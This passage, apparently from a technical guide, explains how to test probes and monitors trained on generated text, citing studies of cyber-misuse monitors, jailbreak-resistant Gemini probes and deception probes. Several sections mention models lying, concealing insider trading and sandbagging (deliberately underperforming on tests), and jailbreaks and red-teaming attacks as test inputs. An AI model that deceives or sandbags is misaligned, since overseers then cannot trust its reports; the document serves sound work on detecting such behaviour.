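Generated sets are often half positive, while in real traffic the concept may occur in one message in a hundred. The error rates in this table are invented:

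| | Share positive | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated test set | 50% | 95% | 1% | 99% |
| Real traffic, same error rates | 1% | 95% | 1% | 49% |
| Real traffic, more false alarms | 1% | 95% | 5% | 16% |
| Real traffic, more false alarms and more misses | 1% | 80% | 5% | 14% |

The first drop comes only from the concept's rarity, and the builder can calculate it in advance. The second comes from a higher false-positive rate on real text than on the generated set, which would produce 4,950 false alarms in 100,000 messages instead of 990. The extra misses in the last row barely change the precision, though they matter a lot to anyone who needs to catch every case.

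Error rates can differ this much in practice. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) describe a probe that flags when a user requests a cyberattack or an AI agent helps with one. They tested it on records of whole agent sessions, called traces, some generated by an automated attacker they built to provoke misuse and others taken from deployment. At the same threshold, the probe flagged 0.21% of the harmless generated traces and 1.32% of the harmless deployment traces. It caught 92.1% of the harmful generated traces and 72.7% of the harmful deployment traces.

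If 1% of traces were harmful, those rates would give a precision of 82% on generated traces and 36% on deployment traces. The 0.21% false-alarm rate has a standard error of 0.15 percentage points, so the sixfold difference is only approximate. At a looser threshold, the false-alarm rates were 2.48% and 6.93%. This probe's training data included deployment traces, so a probe trained only on generated traces might do worse.

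This problem can leave AUROC unchanged, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose the scores of negatives are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those of positives with mean 3 and the same standard deviation. The AUROC is 0.983, and a threshold of 2.33 gives a false-positive rate of 1% and catches 75% of positives. Now suppose every score is 1 point higher on real text, perhaps because real messages are longer. The order hasn't changed, so the AUROC is still 0.983, but the false-positive rate at the old threshold is now 9%. If 1% of messages are positive, precision falls from 43% to 9%.

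*Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) found a similar pattern in detectors of AI-written text. On text from unfamiliar sources, performance at a fixed threshold fell much more than AUROC did. A test report should therefore give both error rates at the threshold the monitor will use.

The builder can estimate the real false-positive rate without labelling anything, provided the concept is rare. The share of traffic that the detector flags is r = πT + (1 − π)F, which rearranges to

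F = (r − πT) / (1 − π)

If the detector flags 6% of real messages and 1% of them are positive, the false-positive rate on real messages, F, is between 5.1% (if the detector catches every positive) and 6.1% (if it catches none). A builder who had measured a false-positive rate of 1% on the generated set would then know that the threshold was too low. The builder would still need labelled real examples to estimate how many positives the detector misses, because the count of flagged messages doesn't show this.

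### Testing in four steps

To find out where a detector loses accuracy, the builder can test it on four sets of text:

| Step | Test texts | What is new to the detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Held-out texts from the training generator | Only the individual texts |
| 2 | Texts from another generator, using the same prompts | A different style and different favourite situations |
| 3 | Texts from that second generator, matched to deployment | Realistic formats, lengths and proportions of each kind |
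| 4 | Real texts | Everything the builder failed to anticipate |

The detector, its threshold and the definition of the concept have to stay the same throughout. Step 3 reuses the second generator so that the drop in accuracy at that step reflects the new formats and proportions, not another change of generator. For the envy detector, the texts in step 3 might be long chat messages with typing errors, in which only one sentence expresses envy.

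Many published scores, including AxBench's, come from step 1 or something close to it. A builder with no real text can still do steps 2 and 3, but should describe the result as an upper estimate. A small drop at step 2 is weak evidence that accuracy will be high at step 4, because different generators tend to produce examples about the same situations.

Each drop needs a margin of error. Suppose a detector catches 95% of 200 generated positives and 80% of 50 real ones. The drop is 15 percentage points, with a standard error of

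√(0.95 × 0.05 / 200 + 0.80 × 0.20 / 50) ≈ 0.059

The 95% interval therefore runs from about 3 to 27 points. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the 50 real texts, so generating more examples would hardly narrow the interval.

Goodfire's three test sets for Rakuten correspond roughly to steps 1, 3 and 4. Goodfire focused on recall (the true-positive rate) because a missed address or phone number is worse than a false alarm. It compared three families of probe with a baseline, a smaller language model fine-tuned for the task.

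Attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token, held up better on real messages than simpler probes on raw activations, but not as well as the sparse autoencoder probes. When Goodfire required a detector to mark exactly the right tokens, the autoencoder probes matched the baseline, but when marking at least half of them was enough, the baseline did better. The metric can therefore matter as much as the test set, and a builder should choose both before seeing the scores.

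*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes a more detailed version of step 4 for probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Google DeepMind's researchers tracked nine separate error rates:

- **False alarms:** ordinary short prompts, short prompts that resemble attacks, harmless conversations of several turns that resemble attacks, and long samples of random traffic.
- **Misses:** short attacks, attacks spread over several turns, attacks in long texts, known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), and attacks from automated red-teaming.

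The training data included no long texts or jailbreaks, so the scores on those inputs measured how well the probes worked on new kinds of text. Existing probe designs did badly on long inputs. An average over the nine rates would have hidden this weakness, especially if short prompts were more numerous. The researchers chose thresholds on a different distribution from the test sets, so they could not tune a threshold to the texts used to test it.

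### How far scores have fallen

Alfano and colleagues changed one feature of their training data at a time. Each row below compares two probes on the same test traces, but only the first probe was trained on traces of that type. The scores are partial AUROCs, which cover only false-positive rates up to 10%, rescaled so that 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Test traces | Trained on the same type | Trained on another type |
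|---|---|---|
| Generated by the model Beam | 0.926 | 0.897 (generated by DeepSeek V4.1) |
| Tools that actually ran | 0.903 | 0.892 (simulated tools) |
| Adversarial requests | 0.917 | 0.910 (direct requests) |
| Deployment and outside vendors | 0.836 (mixed sources) | 0.698 (generated traces only) |

The probe trained only on generated traces scored 0.937 on new traces of the same sort and 0.698 on those from deployment and vendors. Changes within the generated data had much smaller effects. Changing the generator lowered the score by at most 0.029, and the other two changes lowered it even less. In the opposite directions, the changes made almost no difference or helped slightly. A builder who tested only these changes would wrongly conclude that the probe was robust.

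The training sets in the last row were about the same size, so the gain of 0.138 came from their content, not their size. Adding the other sources lowered the score on generated traces by only 0.007. Alfano and colleagues ranked three probe designs in the same order on both test sets, and the probe that keeps a running memory of the session came first. In this case, the generated test was good enough for choosing a design, but not for predicting how well it would work.

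In studies of deception, a probe's score on one dataset can be a poor guide to its score on another. Natarajan and colleagues' generic probe scored between 0.374 and 0.984 on their ten datasets. It did best when the model had simply been told to convince someone of a falsehood, and worst when a role put the model under pressure to lie about something it knew. Authorship can't explain these differences, because the aim is to catch a model lying, so most of the text is model-written even in deployment.

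Probes for particular types of deception scored much higher on those researchers' generated tests, reaching 0.999 on evasion, 0.993 on hoaxes and 0.989 on forgery. On the ten other datasets, even picking the best probe for each one after the test gave an average of only 0.797. The generated tests had new wording, but the method of producing deception was much the same as in training. The researchers instructed a model to show or avoid the behaviour, and the probes had also learned from pairs of contrasting instructions.

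In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained lie detectors for four open models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, and also tested them on types of lie missing from the training data. Access to more of the model's layers didn't always help with the new types, although making the detectors larger did. More information about familiar lies therefore can't reliably replace examples of other lies.

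To be informative, a new test set has to change how the concept shows in the text. Changing the topic alone is too easy a test. In *Rift* (2026), a probe that learned to recognise lies about one subject, such as geography, scored a perfect 1.000 on lies about others, such as science. But the examples for every subject used the same template, and the paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned the template. Similarly, the envy detector could pass a test set covering work, home and sport just by recognising forced smiles.

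### When scores hold up

Testing on different data doesn't always lower the score. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained linear probes to detect harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B. The training requests came from one harmful and one harmless dataset. The researchers also disguised some harmful requests with jailbreaks and made some harmful-looking requests harmless, for example by asking the model only to count the words. The unseen test used other datasets, with jailbreaks and changes that made requests harmless that were missing from the training data. AUROC was 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on the 3,850 unseen examples.

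Before training the probes, the researchers removed formatting differences between the harmful and harmless datasets. For example, every harmful example was an instruction and only the harmless dataset contained questions, so a question mark revealed the label. They expect that without this step the probes would have learned these differences and done worse on unseen data. The result is good evidence that a probe can stay accurate on data from a very different source when its training data contains few false clues and plenty of hard negatives.

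It is weaker evidence about real traffic, because the unseen examples still came from researchers' collections, where many harmful requests are blatant. Schwarz's detectors were also nearly perfect on a broad test but much worse on matched pairs. A detector can score high on several benchmarks because they all lack subtle cases.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues also reached the opposite conclusion from Goodfire about sparse autoencoders. Probes on about 20 autoencoder features were nearly perfect on familiar data but clearly worse on unseen data, while ordinary linear probes held up. Goodfire suggests several reasons for the difference, including a larger shift, Japanese text, a smaller autoencoder, and the need to label individual tokens instead of whole prompts. Neither team's ranking is a safe guide for a third task, so a builder should compare the methods on the shift the detector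 will face.

Another objection is that real text is increasingly generated. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) make this argument for their benchmark, which uses generated medical posts, job applications and interviews with nurses to test explanations of how concepts such as age or work experience affect a model's predictions. They reason that many future inputs will come from language models, which makes a generated test more realistic than it used to be. Human raters also found the texts fluent and coherent, and confirmed that they expressed the intended concepts.

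The argument is strongest for a monitor that checks a model's own replies. It also means that a detector which mistakes a generator's style for the concept may raise many false alarms, because much of the text it checks in use will have that style. But a generated test set can still differ in content from the model-written text found in use. People who ask a chatbot to polish a complaint about a sister supply the details of the quarrel, while a test builder's prompt usually leaves some of those details to the generator. Toker and colleagues themselves found that generation without randomness gave generic, repetitive texts, so they added invented personas and outlines taken from real posts to vary them.

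Their results also show that the ranking of methods can reverse between benchmarks. On an earlier benchmark with human-written edits of restaurant reviews, explanations based on model-written edits had beaten those based on finding similar texts. On *LIBERTy*, explanations based on finding similar texts did better. Toker and colleagues attribute this mainly to how the two benchmarks define the right answer. People and models edit a review in much the same way, so methods that imitate human edits score well on a benchmark built from them. The change of author alone therefore does not explain the reversal.

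### Finding the cause of a drop

A lower score on real text can mean that the detector learned the wrong pattern, that the real labels are wrong, or that the real cases are subtler. More varied training data helps with the first problem but can't fix the second. Each cause calls for its own comparison:

| Possible cause | What to compare | What to keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution shift | A detector trained on generated text and one trained on real text | The real test texts and the type of detector |
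| Label error | Scores before and after people recheck the labels | The texts and the detector |
| Typicality | Generated and real texts that people rate as equally obvious | The detector |

**Distribution shift.** If a detector trained on real text does well where one trained on generated text fails, the activations contain the information and the second detector learned the wrong direction. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) makes this comparison between deception datasets. The first two target datasets involve a model that may conceal insider trading, and the third involves sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test.

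| Target | Trained on another dataset | Trained on the target |
|---|---|---|
| Insider trading, confirmation | 0.874 | 0.936 |
| Insider trading, report | 0.706 | 0.950 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.869 |

For the report and for sandbagging, most of the shortfall disappears when the probe is trained on the target. That probe used only the 100 directions in which the activations vary most, unlike the first. This restriction could only have hurt its performance, so the comparison probably understates the effect of the shift. Checkervarty's probes trained on real examples, which reached about 0.98 for every concept, served the same purpose.

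A high score from a detector trained on the target shows only that something separates the two classes, and that could be a quirk of the dataset. Natarajan and colleagues' probes scored at least 0.993 on nine of ten datasets when trained and tested on the same one, and some of that may reflect such quirks. Running the word classifier on the real texts will catch the simplest quirks.

Adding real data can also leave part of the gap unexplained. When trained on mixed data, Alfano and colleagues' probe still scored 0.930 on generated traces and 0.836 on the others. The remaining difference could come from subtler cases, less accurate labels, or too few training traces of the right type.

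**Label error.** Wrong labels pull the measured AUROC towards 0.5. Suppose a share a of the texts labelled positive are really negative, and a share b of those labelled negative are really positive. If the mislabelled texts get typical scores for their true class, then

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (true AUROC − 0.5)(1 − a − b)

The formula follows from counting pairs of one text labeled positive and one labeled negative. If both labels are right, the detector ranks the pair correctly with probability equal to the true AUROC. If both are wrong, that probability is 1 minus the true AUROC. If only one is wrong, the two texts belong to the same class, so the probability is one half. With 10% of labels wrong on each side, a true AUROC of 0.98 is measured as 0.5 + 0.48 × 0.8 = 0.884.

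Label error distorts measured accuracy far more when positives are rare. If 1,000 of 100,000 real messages are positive and a labeller is 99% accurate on both classes, the labeller correctly marks 990 positives but also marks 990 of the 99,000 negatives as positive. Half of the labelled positives are then wrong, and a detector with a true AUROC of 0.98 appears to score 0.74. A second person should therefore check every text labelled positive, which is 1,980 messages in this example.

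People should recheck labels without seeing the detector's scores. If they reread only the texts on which the detector and the label disagree, every correction will raise the detector's measured accuracy, and wrong labels that the detector agrees with will remain uncorrected.

Rechecking isn't enough for some concepts, such as deception. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers currently lack examples they can confidently label as strategically deceptive or honest. The label depends on what the model was trying to do, since a false statement may be an honest mistake. If so, nobody can tell how much of a deception probe's drop in accuracy is due to the probe itself, and step 4 gives only a rough answer.

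**Typicality.** The builder needs people to rate how obvious each generated and real positive is, using the same scale for both. Comparing the detector's scores on the two sets at each level then shows whether real texts are harder than equally obvious generated ones.

The three comparisons can be combined. Suppose the envy detector scores 0.978 on the generated set and 0.82 on real text. Raters judge 95% of the generated positives to be obvious, compared with half of the real ones. The detector scores 0.99 on obvious generated envy and 0.75 on subtle generated envy, so its score on the generated set would be 0.87 if the set had the same mix as real text. People then recheck the real labels and find that 5% of the supposed positives contain no envy, spread evenly across the obvious and subtle examples. Reversing the formula gives a corrected score on real text of 0.5 + 0.32 / 0.95 = 0.837.

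| | AUROC | Drop | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated set | 0.978 | | |
| Generated set, weighted to the real mix | 0.870 | 0.108 | Typicality |
| Real text, corrected labels | 0.837 | 0.033 | Shift |
| Real text, original labels | 0.820 | 0.017 | Label error |

In this invented case, about two thirds of the drop comes from the shortage of subtle examples. New training data in a more realistic format would recover 0.033 at most. The figure for shift is what remains after the other two corrections, so it also includes any errors in them. Training a detector on real text provides a separate check. If that detector also scores about 0.84, the remaining difference probably reflects harder texts rather than a wrongly learned direction.

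The builder can practise this on data with known faults. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, built such datasets for models that first detect concepts and then use them to make a decision. One contains pictures of robots and another Sudoku boards, and a known rule determines every correct label. The researchers can introduce one fault at a time by flipping a chosen share of the training labels, blurring the images to obscure concepts, or adding atypical boards with missing or invalid symbols. A builder could likewise flip 5% of the test labels in a generated envy set, or remove its subtle texts, and then check whether the three comparisons identify the right cause.

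## Adding curated human data

The last of the four test steps needs real text, so even a builder who generates every training example has to collect some. The main decision is whether to train on it as well. Keeping all of it for the test gives the most precise measurement but does nothing for the detector. Adding a few dozen human examples at the end of training takes little away from the test and can improve the detector a good deal. A full mixture, with human and generated examples together from the start, usually takes hundreds of human examples or more. (Human text can also seed the generator's prompts, which requires no labels.)

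### Where to find human text

Existing labelled datasets are the cheapest source of human data. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) collects 113 yes/no classification datasets to compare probes on sparse autoencoders with simpler methods. They include datasets on toxic chats, hate speech, spam, clickbait, ethical judgements, and worry, happiness and sadness in tweets. Each dataset has at least 100 test examples, and the average is 1,945.

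None of the 113 covers envy, but someone building an envy probe can still generate a set for worry with the same kind of prompts and checks as the envy set, train a probe on it, and test that probe on the human-written tweets. The drop in AUROC on the tweets gives a rough idea of how much the generated envy set will overstate accuracy.

A second source is public text that was collected for another purpose and then relabelled. A model can do the labelling cheaply, but its labels need checking, especially for rare categories. In *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, classifiers trained on a model's labels systematically missed rare cases. They also stopped improving sooner as training data grew, and their predictions varied more between training runs.

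The third source is samples of real use from people who have agreed to share them. These are the closest match to the detector's eventual inputs, but positives may be very rare. If 1% of messages are envious, finding 150 positives means reading about 15,000 messages. Reading only the messages that the detector flags is quicker, but it leaves out any positives the detector missed, so the detector will seem to miss nothing.

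A compromise is to sample flagged and unflagged messages separately. Suppose the detector flags 1,000 of 10,000 messages. The builder reads 300 of the flagged messages and finds 60 envious ones, which implies about 200 among all 1,000. The builder also reads 300 of the 9,000 unflagged messages and finds one envious one, which implies about 30 among all 9,000. The estimated detection rate is 200/230, or 87%. If the second sample had contained two envious messages, the estimate would be 77%, so the builder should read more unflagged messages than flagged ones.

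### High-stakes conversations as a worked case

McKenzie and colleagues trained a probe on generated text to detect high-stakes conversations, in which a model's output could lead to significant harm. They tested it on data from other sources, then measured how much a few examples from those sources would help. When they simply asked GPT-4o for high-stakes and low-stakes texts, the results relied too much on particular words, so they generated the examples in stages.

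GPT-4o first wrote pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes. Each prompt specified a topic, a group of people and a reason why the stakes might be high. For example, given the environment as the topic, teachers and students as the group, and permanent harm as the reason, GPT-4o described one class that finds dead fish near a chemical plant and another that is losing interest in its compost heap.

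GPT-4o then turned each pair of situations into two messages, with an instruction to make them as similar as possible. In the example, both writers sound anxious. One asks how to gather evidence against the plant, and the other how to revive the students' enthusiasm. The researchers varied four features of the messages:

| Feature | Values |
|---|---|
| Language | English (61% of the final set), Hindi, German, French |
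| Length | About 20, 50, 100 or 200 words |
| Tone | Casual, overly polite, vulnerable, angry |
| Form | Question, prompt to a chatbot, response to the situation, a character's view, third-person statement |

Finally, GPT-4o rated the stakes of each message and its own confidence, both from 1 to 10. The researchers dropped messages with stakes of 4 to 7 or confidence below 8. They also trained a bag-of-words classifier and removed messages dominated by the words it relied on most. The classifier was 88.9% accurate on the training data. Words such as "crisis" and "emergency" pointed to high stakes, while "minor", "delightful" and "whiskers" pointed to low stakes.

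About 8,000 examples remained. A probe trained on one language, length, tone or form worked well on the others, which suggested that none of these features was a proxy for the stakes.

### How different the external data was

The researchers tested the probe on six external datasets. One of them, a set of conversations in which AI agents use tools, is itself generated, but by other people for another purpose. To measure how far each dataset differed from the training data, they compared word frequencies using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

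KL = Σ p(w) ln(p(w) / q(w))

Here p(w) is word w's share of the external text, and q(w) is its share of the training text. The sum is 0 if every word has the same share in both texts. They also measured perplexity, which is higher when a language model predicts the text less well.

| Test data | Mean length in tokens | KL divergence | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated, held out | 99 | 0.02 | 10.43 |
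| Chats with harmful requests | 276 | 1.77 | 6.28 |
| Medical reports | 785 | 1.76 | 8.25 |
| Doctor–patient dialogues | 328 | 2.50 | 6.03 |
| Agents using tools | 804 | 2.11 | 7.05 |
| Social media posts on mental health | 170 | 1.81 | 13.17 |
| Prompts written to provoke harmful answers | 23 | 0.82 | 14.98 |

The held-out generated texts use almost the same words as the training data, while every external set is far from it.

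The probe's AUROC was above 0.99 on the held-out generated texts and averaged 0.916 on the external sets. There, it detected only 43% of high-stakes cases at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 55% for the best language model monitor.

A larger difference in vocabulary didn't always mean a lower score. The probe scored 0.95 on the chats with harmful requests and 0.90 on the provocative prompts, whose vocabulary was much closer to the training data. McKenzie and colleagues trace many of the errors to missing context. The probe raised false alarms on very short posts such as "What's the schedule?". It also missed cases where the stakes depended on how a company used the model. For example, a routine stock price matters more when traders act on it.

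Hand-written tests also showed that individual words could sway the probe. It flagged a message from someone who had collected a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", but not the same message without the word "emergency". Phrases such as "minor wound" sometimes lowered the score in a serious situation. Both "emergency" and "minor" were among the words that the bag-of-words classifier had relied on most, so filtering had not fully removed these clues. A builder can write such tests in an afternoon by putting the most predictive words into texts with the opposite label.

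### Two limits of the external test

The external sets contain only fairly clear cases, because the researchers had GPT-4o rate these texts too and again dropped those with stakes of 4 to 7 or low confidence. The score of 0.916 therefore measures performance on new sources but not on subtler examples, and it would probably be lower on a random sample of real conversations.

GPT-4o also labelled both the training and test data, so a probe could score well by copying how GPT-4o labels high stakes. To check the labels, the researchers rated about 20 texts from each external set themselves. They agreed with GPT-4o on 87% of the yes/no labels and with each other on 78%, so GPT-4o's labels are about as good as one person's.

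The check doesn't rule out copying, however. Suppose the 13% of labels on which people disagreed with GPT-4o were random errors, spread evenly over both classes. By the formula for label error, even a perfect detector would have a measured AUROC of only

0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.13 − 0.13) = 0.87

The probe scored 0.916, so either the people were wrong in many of these cases or the probe had learned some of GPT-4o's quirks. A test set that people label independently would help show which explanation is right.

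### Adding a few examples from deployment

Four of the six external datasets had a separate development set. McKenzie and colleagues used these texts as stand-ins for examples from deployment, half of them high-stakes, and compared three ways of training:

- on the deployment examples alone
- on the generated set first, followed by 20 passes over the deployment examples
- on both together, with each deployment example repeated five times

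Adding 32 deployment examples after training on the generated set clearly improved the probe. With more deployment examples, the probe overtook Llama-3.3-70B, the best prompted model. The generated set helped a lot when deployment examples were scarce, and it still helped a little with 256 of them.

Training on the curated and generated examples together worked slightly worse than training on the generated set first and then the curated one. One possible reason is that the 32 curated examples, even repeated five times, make up only 2% of a mixture with 8,000 generated ones, so they have little effect on the probe.

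The deployment examples came from the same datasets as the test texts, so the gain shows how well a probe adapts to a source the builder already has, not how well it will do on a new one. Adapting to a known source often matters more for a monitor that will run on a single product.

### What share of the training data should be human

Studies of other text tasks also find that a small amount of human data is worth adding. In *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, Ashok and May (2024) used eight datasets for checking claims against a text or answering questions about it. They kept the training set size fixed and replaced more and more of the human examples with generated ones. On almost all the datasets, performance fell only slightly when up to 90% of the human data was replaced, but fell much more when the last 10% was replaced. In training sets of 5,000 examples, including 125 human examples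 reliably gave better results than including none.

Human examples also helped when the test data came from a different dataset, so the benefit didn't come only from quirks shared by the human training and test data. On most of the claim-checking datasets, models trained on generated claims did worse even though those claims had fewer duplicates than the human ones, so repetition doesn't explain the difference.

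Ashok and May then estimated how many generated examples would do the work of 200 human ones. They fitted the score of purely generated sets of size n with a curve:

score = a + b ln n

The curve gives n, the number of generated examples needed to match the score reached after adding 200 human examples to a set. On WANLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, matching that score would have taken an average of 17,671 extra generated examples. The average was 281,951 on a dataset about fairy tales, while the median on FEVER, a claim-checking dataset, was only 237. These figures are very rough because n grows exponentially with the score, multiplying by about 2.7 for each rise of b.

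Generating 17,671 examples would cost about $1 at the rate Wu and colleagues paid, while 200 human labels would cost $12 at the rate Li and colleagues paid. But the scores of Checkervarty's probes levelled off as generated examples were added, often well below the scores achieved with real examples. Generating more examples would not close that gap, so generation would be the better buy only if scores kept rising.

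*When Does Synthetic Patent Data Help?* (Yousefiramandi and Cooney, 2026) tested generated text where real data was scarce, training classifiers to assign patents to 64 categories. With 165 real patents, one classifier had an F1 score of 0.120. Adding thousands of generated texts raised the score to 0.702, but repeating the 165 patents until the training set was equally large raised it to 0.678. Most of the gain therefore came from training on more examples, even if they were duplicates.

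They also varied the share of real text in sets of equal size:

| Training set | BERT-for-Patents | ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Real patents only, repeated | 0.678 | 0.354 |
| About 20–30% real | 0.704 | 0.519 |
| Generated only | 0.290 | 0.183 |

(A numerical fault explains part of ModernBERT's worst score. A rerun gave about 0.274.)

*Augmenting Human-Annotated Training Data with Large Language Model Generation and Distillation* (Borchers, Koedinger and colleagues, 2025) found a similar optimum, 80% generated and 20% human text, for a classifier of open-ended answers. With only 165 real patents available, the 20–30% human share must consist largely of repeated copies, so a builder doesn't need one new human text for every four generated ones. Generated text helps less as the amount of real data grows. With 9,566 real patents, adding it raised the score only from 0.876 to 0.883.

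Other results suggest that adding human data isn't always necessary or helpful. In *Text Classification in the LLM Era* (2025), classifiers trained only on text from several generators were competitive with those trained on real data for some tasks. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) studies chat model training, where a human example cost about 130 times as much as a generated one. With a $13,000 budget, no mixture of the two beat using only the better source. Small amounts of human data even made one model worse than it had been with no training, and it took about 6,000 examples to recover.

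That study measured how often a model's replies won a comparison, not how well they matched people's labels. Its result is therefore only weak evidence that adding 32 human examples to a probe's training data would do harm, but the possibility is worth checking.

The evidence on training order also conflicts. Yousefiramandi and Cooney got better results from shuffling real and generated text than from training on one after the other. They trained whole networks, which can easily overfit when the last stage uses only 165 patents. The attention probe that McKenzie and colleagues used has only 16,384 parameters, so it may have been less prone to overfitting. Training a probe both ways takes minutes, and a few dozen human-written texts outside the training and test sets can show which works better.

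### Which inputs to add

The choice of human examples can matter more than their number. The training set in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* had only 3,175 examples: 1,928 short requests for help with cyberattacks, 1,206 ordinary short prompts and 41 attacks spread over several turns. Cybersecurity experts selected and labelled the short cyberattack requests. The ordinary prompts included real user traffic with personal information removed. The training and test traffic came from two different Google products.

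Google DeepMind's researchers also trained one probe design, an attention probe, with and without long texts:

| Error | No long texts in training | Long texts in training |
|---|---|---|
| Missed attacks in long texts | 87.9% | 1.3% |
| Missed short attacks | 10.0% | 9.4% |
| Missed attacks over several turns | 35.9% | 29.3% |
| Missed attacks from automated red-teaming | 43.4% | 35.5% |
| Missed known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 3.3% |
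| False alarms on long harmless texts | 0.0% | 1.2% |

Adding long texts almost eliminated misses on long texts but changed the other errors far less. A builder should therefore check which kinds of real text the detector gets wrong and collect more of those, because a general sample may contain very few.

Training on long texts took 22 times the resources, so the researchers looked for a probe design that didn't need them. One probe averages its scores over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average, which keeps the rest of a long prompt from diluting the score of a short attack. Trained only on short inputs, it missed 3.0% of attacks in long texts. But it missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns and 42% of those from red-teaming, so a better design doesn't remove the need for varied training data.

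The long attacks also show how to make more examples from a small number of human ones. The researchers inserted short requests at the start, at the end or near the end of a long prompt full of code. A builder could similarly put a real envious sentence into a long email about a broken boiler. All versions of a sentence must then go in the same set, either training or test. Of the 2,147 long attacks the researchers checked, 1,711 contained a request that was also in the short training data, so they excluded those attacks from the evaluation.

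### Faults in human data

Human labels can be wrong even in well-known datasets. Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models judge 1,000 sentences from CoLA, a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical English. The majority vote disagreed with 25% of the labels. Native speakers disagreed with 13% in an earlier check, so some of the 25% is probably model error. Still, anyone who uses an old dataset as the final test should relabel a sample of it first.

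Human datasets also contain accidental clues to the label. In a dataset of human and ChatGPT texts, Kantamneni and colleagues found that the ChatGPT texts were more likely to end with a full stop and the human ones with a space. A single autoencoder feature that responded mostly to punctuation separated the two classes with an AUROC of 0.82. Similar clues arise when only one class has been through a cleaning program. The builder should therefore format all texts in the same way, then run the word classifier on them.

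A single source may cover only a small part of a concept. The medical reports in the high-stakes study, for example, all came from one website. Taking 50 texts from each of four sources is usually better than taking 200 from one, as long as every source has both positive and negative examples.

Privacy limits what a builder can collect. People who post about their mental health haven't necessarily agreed to help train a monitor, even if the dataset's licence allows it. Removing names and addresses helps, but the placeholders can become a new clue for the monitor if they appear mainly in positive examples. McKenzie and colleagues also warn that detectors of sensitive traits, such as a user's vulnerability, could make manipulation and surveillance easier.

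Public datasets may also be in the training data of the models involved. There was only one dataset per task that Ashok and May could be sure GPT-3.5 had never seen, and they note that prior exposure could make generated data look better than it is. The generator may also copy test texts into a concept detector's training set. Lago and colleagues found many near-copies of human texts in their generated sets, so the builder should search the training set for near-copies of test texts and remove them. If the monitored model has memorised the test texts, its activations on them may differ from those on new text.

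The model won't have memorised recent text, but a chatbot may have written it. Text from before 2022 is almost certainly human-written but is more likely to be in the training data. Private messages from before 2022, shared with permission, avoid both problems.

### Splitting a small budget

When human-written text is limited, most of it should go to the test set. Generated text can replace human text in training, with some loss of performance, but testing on it doesn't measure how well the detector works on human text. The benefit of adding human text to training also comes early, from the first 32 examples in one study and the first 125 in another. The following split is a judgement based on those results, and nobody has tested it. It assumes that half the texts are positive.

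| Human texts | Training | Choosing settings | Test | Standard error of an 80% detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 5.7 points |
| 200 | 32 | 0 | 168 | 4.4 points |
| 500 | 100 | 100 | 300 | 3.3 points |

With 100 texts, moving 32 to training would raise the standard error to 6.9 points, and the builder might be unable to tell whether the added training texts had helped. With 200, the builder can spare 32 for training but should fix the order of training and the other settings in advance. With 500, the builder can use a separate 100 to choose these settings. Choosing them on the test set would favour whichever options happened to suit those particular texts.

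The builder should draw the test texts first, at random, and keep the subtle and disputed ones. The training texts don't have to be representative, so they can come from the kinds of text that the generator handles worst. All texts by one person should go in the same set, either training or test.

When there are several sources, keeping one entirely for the test is worthwhile. McKenzie and colleagues did this with two of their six datasets. The probe beat every other monitor except those based on Llama-3.3-70B on the provocative prompts, but did worse than almost all of them on the mental health posts. Neither result could have been predicted from the four development datasets, where the probe had performed about as well as the other monitors.

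Even 150 negatives are too few to measure a false-positive rate of 1%, since only 1.5 false alarms are expected. When the concept is rare, the share of unlabelled traffic that the detector flags gives a better estimate, without using any labelled texts.

If the detector misses a kind of envy in the test, the builder should collect or generate new examples of that kind for training. Moving the missed texts themselves into the training set would remove the hardest cases from the test, so the next score would be higher even if the detector hadn't improved.
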